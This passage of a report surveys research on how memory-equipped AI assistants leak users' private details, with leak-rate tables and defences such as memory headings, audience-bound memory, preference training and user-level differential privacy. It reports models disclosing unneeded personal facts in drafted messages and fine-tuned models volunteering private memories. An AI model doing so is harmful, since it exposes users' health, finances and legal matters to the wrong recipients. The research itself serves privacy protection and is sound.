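The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, such as a medicine dose or a divorce case number. Each person had about 46 tasks, which involved writing to particular recipients, such as a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 judged which details each task needed and which would be inappropriate to share, from three points of view ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it. The researchers counted only the details on which all three agreed. A typical task had about 7 details to share and 84 to withhold.

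A model then wrote five versions of each message. The violation rate is the share of details the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them.

| Model | Violation rate | Necessary details shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69.1% is the share of details that Qwen leaked at least once over many messages, not the share of messages that leaked something, so small risks add up. If an assistant has a 1% chance of mentioning Dana's illness in each message where it doesn't belong, the chance that it does so at least once in 40 independent messages is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. When GPT-5 wrote one version of each message, it had revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40.

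Mireshghallah and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and usefulness, because GPT-4o revealed the least but also shared the fewest necessary details. The trade-off isn't strict, though, since GPT-5 shared almost as many necessary details as Qwen, and its violation rate was little more than a third of Qwen's.

Many of the mistakes were in how much the model shared about a suitable subject. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Separating financial information from health information wouldn't prevent that. In other mistakes, the model shared information from an unrelated subject, as when one told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence.

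The best evidence for a smaller profile comes from another part of the study. The researchers kept the necessary details in memory fixed and gradually added details that GPT-5 should withhold. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, but it shared no more of the necessary details.

The people were invented, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and another model determined what was appropriate. The violation rates may also be too low, because they count only details that a message stated in full. Huang and colleagues found in *InferPriv* that a request for a fridge for medical supplies can reveal an illness without naming it.

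Training can make the problem worse. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start disclosing private memories unprompted, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute when drafting a visa application. A company that trains its assistant to make more use of personas should therefore test for such disclosures.

### Sorting memories under headings

In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a very simple change. They kept the model and its memories the same but sorted the memories under headings such as "health" and "employment", and let another model add new headings where needed. They then measured how often a memory from one part of life inappropriately influenced a reply about another.

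| Method | Inappropriate influence | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Headings | About 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |

The headings reduced inappropriate influence by 8.8 percentage points on average across seven models, with no loss of helpful memories. Even with the headings, though, the models could read everything, and nearly half of the replies failed.

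Giving the model only the memories whose wording resembled the request protected privacy much more, but it removed most of the useful memories. This test used a simple search to pick memories, whereas Kim and colleagues tested how well a system can work when it has the right ones. The headings also worked less well for memories that belonged to several parts of life, like the pharmacy costs in Dana's budget. This test used no more than about 16 memories per request, so a profile with hundreds might be harder to sort.

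### Keeping track of who was there

Another approach keeps forbidden memories away from the model altogether. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, designed this for assistants that take part in conversations with several people. The system labels each memory with the people who were present when it was recorded. The model may see the memory later only if:

*V* ⊆ *A*

Here *V* is the set of people in the current conversation and *A* is the set of people on the memory's label. Everyone in the current conversation must have been present when the memory was recorded, unless the owner has given them permission.

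Suppose Dana tells her colleague Alice about her illness in a chat that includes the assistant. The assistant can use this information in a later chat with Alice, but not in a group chat that also includes Bob. If the system combines several memories into one summary, only people allowed to see all of those memories may see the summary. If it can't tell who is present, it uses only public information.

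Liu tested two versions of the system on 10,000 generated histories. Neither gave the model a forbidden memory in any of 200,000 cases, whereas an ordinary search did so in 82% of cases. The zero rate was expected because the rule excludes such memories by design. The system also found more of the permitted information it needed. Its top five search results contained 97% of that information, compared with 67% for the ordinary search, which often returned facts about other people instead.

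The rule controls only who receives information. When Dana is alone with her assistant, it can draw on everything, so her illness could still appear in a draft email to her manager, though she would have a chance to remove it before sending. The rule also depends on identifying people correctly, and it doesn't limit what the company itself can see.

### Training models on people's judgements

The remaining option at this stage is to train models to make better choices. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,350 pairs of replies from AI agents in invented situations. They asked 599 people to mark which replies revealed something private, which left out something useful and which they preferred, and to explain why.

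The researchers then trained small models on new replies to the same situations. A judge model compared the replies after reading what people had written about the original pair. Training made the small models more likely to produce the replies that the judge rated better.

| Model | Revealed something private | Left out something useful | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
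| After training with people's explanations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| After training with a separate reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.5, untrained, with a privacy instruction | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |

The explanations seem to have helped. The separate reward model, which had learned only from people's labels and preferences, reduced leaks by about as much but left out more useful information. The trained model still did far worse than GPT-5.5, which had no such training. The privacy instruction alone reduced GPT-5.5's leaks from 23.3% to 14.5% without making it leave out more. That is better than GPT-5 did in CIMemories, where similar instructions reduced violations but also made it leave out necessary details.

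These rates don't show how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only situations in which models had leaked. People also disagreed about what counts as a leak, with any two giving the same answer 78% of the time. A model trained on their judgements may therefore share too much for some users and too little for others.

### Limiting what a trained model reveals

A model trained on many people's chats may reveal something about those people. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) shows that an attacker with a few samples of someone's writing can sometimes tell whether developers fine-tuned a model on that person's data. People who contributed a large share of the data were among the most vulnerable.

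User-level differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much all of one person's data together can change what a system outputs. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A training method *M* meets it if, for every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data:

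Pr[*M(D)* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M(D′)* ∈ *S*] + δ

- *D* might include all of Dana's chats, and *D′* none of them. The limit must also hold with the two swapped.
- *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the trained models that would name Dana's employer when asked.
- ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely a result can become because of one person's data. A smaller ε gives more protection.
- δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceeding that limit.

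Suppose ε is 1, δ is 0 and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the developers used Dana's data, which is odds of 1 to 1. Whatever the observer learns from the model can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72. Odds of 2.72 to 1 are a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, so the observer can become at most about 73% confident. With ε at 8, the same calculation gives 99.97%, which is hardly a limit, although real attacks usually fall short of the theoretical maximum.

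To provide this protection, developers can average the model changes computed from each user's data at every training step and cap the size of that average. They then combine the capped averages from many users and add random noise. Because of the cap, someone with 1,000 chats can't change the model more in one step than someone with a single chat can.

### Why protecting each message isn't enough

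Many systems apply differential privacy to single records, such as one message or one chat, so that *D* and *D′* differ by one record. This gives weaker protection to people with many records. If the limit for one record is ε, the general limit for a person with *k* records is *k*ε (when δ = 0).

Dana has five chats. If each has an ε of 1, the limit for all five is 5, and an observer's confidence could rise from 50% to 99.3%. Developers can sometimes prove a tighter limit for a particular training method, but people with more records still get less protection. The number of records per person can vary widely. In the Enron email collection that Chua and colleagues used, half of the senders had written two emails or fewer, while one had written 5,049.

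Protecting whole users makes a model perform worse. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on up to ten emails from each sender and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. Perplexity was 19.5 without privacy protection, 28.5 with ε at 8 and 35.2 with ε at a stricter 1. On book summaries, where the method protected each book instead of each user, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.3 with ε at 1. GPT-2 is a very old model, so these figures don't show how much the protection would worsen a current one. The noise added for privacy matters less when each training step combines more users, which favours large companies over a project like RLHI with 1,268 people.

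The guarantee also doesn't prevent inferences about Dana from patterns in other people's data, such as a link between pharmacy costs and illness.

### Why it can't hide a persona from the assistant

User-level differential privacy can limit what other people learn about Dana from a model trained on her chats. It can't hide her persona from the assistant that uses it to answer her, because a personalised answer has to depend on her data.

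Suppose the assistant's replies to Dana met the definition with ε at 1 and δ at 0, and that her persona led it to write short drafts 90% of the time and long ones 10% of the time. Without her data, it could write long drafts at most 2.72 times as often, or 27% of the time, so at least 73% of its drafts would still be short. A smaller ε would leave even less room for personalisation.

A company could still use differential privacy in training and give the assistant an ordinary persona when it replies. But it would then need other measures to protect the persona, such as access controls and deletion.

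### Keeping the profile on the user's device

A persona could also stay on Dana's phone. If the model that reads it runs there too, the company does not need to receive the persona or her chats.

The main obstacle is that phones can run only fairly small models. Kim and colleagues improved the performance of a small model, Mistral 7B, by having it summarise each past session and then work from its summaries. Its F1 score rose by 13 points, to about 42, still well below the 55.8 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored with the full sessions. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that private, local personalisation may be possible, but they didn't test it on a phone.

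As a compromise, the phone could store the persona and send only the relevant lines to a larger model. When Dana asked for an email, the company would receive "prefers short drafts" but not the rest of the persona. It could still save those lines and reassemble the persona over time, so Dana would depend on its promise not to. She would also have to protect the phone from anyone who might pick it up.

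### Studying chats without profiling anyone

A company that only wants to learn how people use its assistant doesn't need personas. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying large numbers of chats. A model summarises each chat, leaving out identifying details, and the system groups similar chats and describes each group. It drops groups with too few chats or users, and another model checks the descriptions for private information.

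These safeguards depend on models following instructions, so nobody can state exactly how much protection they give. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from such descriptions.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a similar system at Google with differential privacy. It also groups chats, but it adds noise when it forms the groups and counts their members, and it skips groups that seem too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each chat from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the description, which can't repeat a chat because it never receives the chats. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (November 2026) reported using Urania to study requests for AI-generated images without anyone viewing the images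 or conversations.

Urania's guarantee covers one chat at a time, so it protects frequent users less. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) explains that to protect a user across all their chats, such a system has to limit how much each person contributes and add up the privacy loss across every stage. Urania's guarantee also covers only the published descriptions, and the company still has the original chats.

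An assistant can't use this kind of analysis to learn what Dana likes, but a company could use it to choose better defaults, which would reduce the need for personas.

### Comparing the measures

The table matches each measure to the part of an information flow that it mainly controls.

| Measure | Flow parameter | Tested cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas limited to response preferences | Information type | No direct comparison with richer personas | The chats that the model reads, and preferences that hint at a trait |
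| Bans on sensitive traits | Information type | No direct test; a thinner memory completed fewer tasks | Secrets spread across harmless facts, and other people's information |
| Asking the user | Transmission principle | Little evidence | Whatever the user agrees to save |
| Memory divided by context | Transmission principle | None with the right sessions; a simple search lost most useful memories | Unnecessary details within the same context |
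| Memories under headings | Transmission principle | None found | All memories, since the model still reads them |
| Audience-bound memory | Recipient | None found | Drafts written for the user alone, and everything the company stores |
| Training on privacy judgements | Information type and recipient | Little change in useful details left out by the best small model | Private details in 29% of that model's replies to difficult cases |
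| User-level differential privacy in training | Recipient (anyone who uses the model) | Perplexity 46% to 80% higher for GPT-2 on emails | Stored chats, and any persona used for replies |
| On-device profile | Recipient (the company) | Lower accuracy from a small model | Anything the device sends, and the device itself |
| Aggregate-only analysis | Subject (a group instead of a person) | No personalisation | Stored chats, and frequent users if the guarantee covers single chats |
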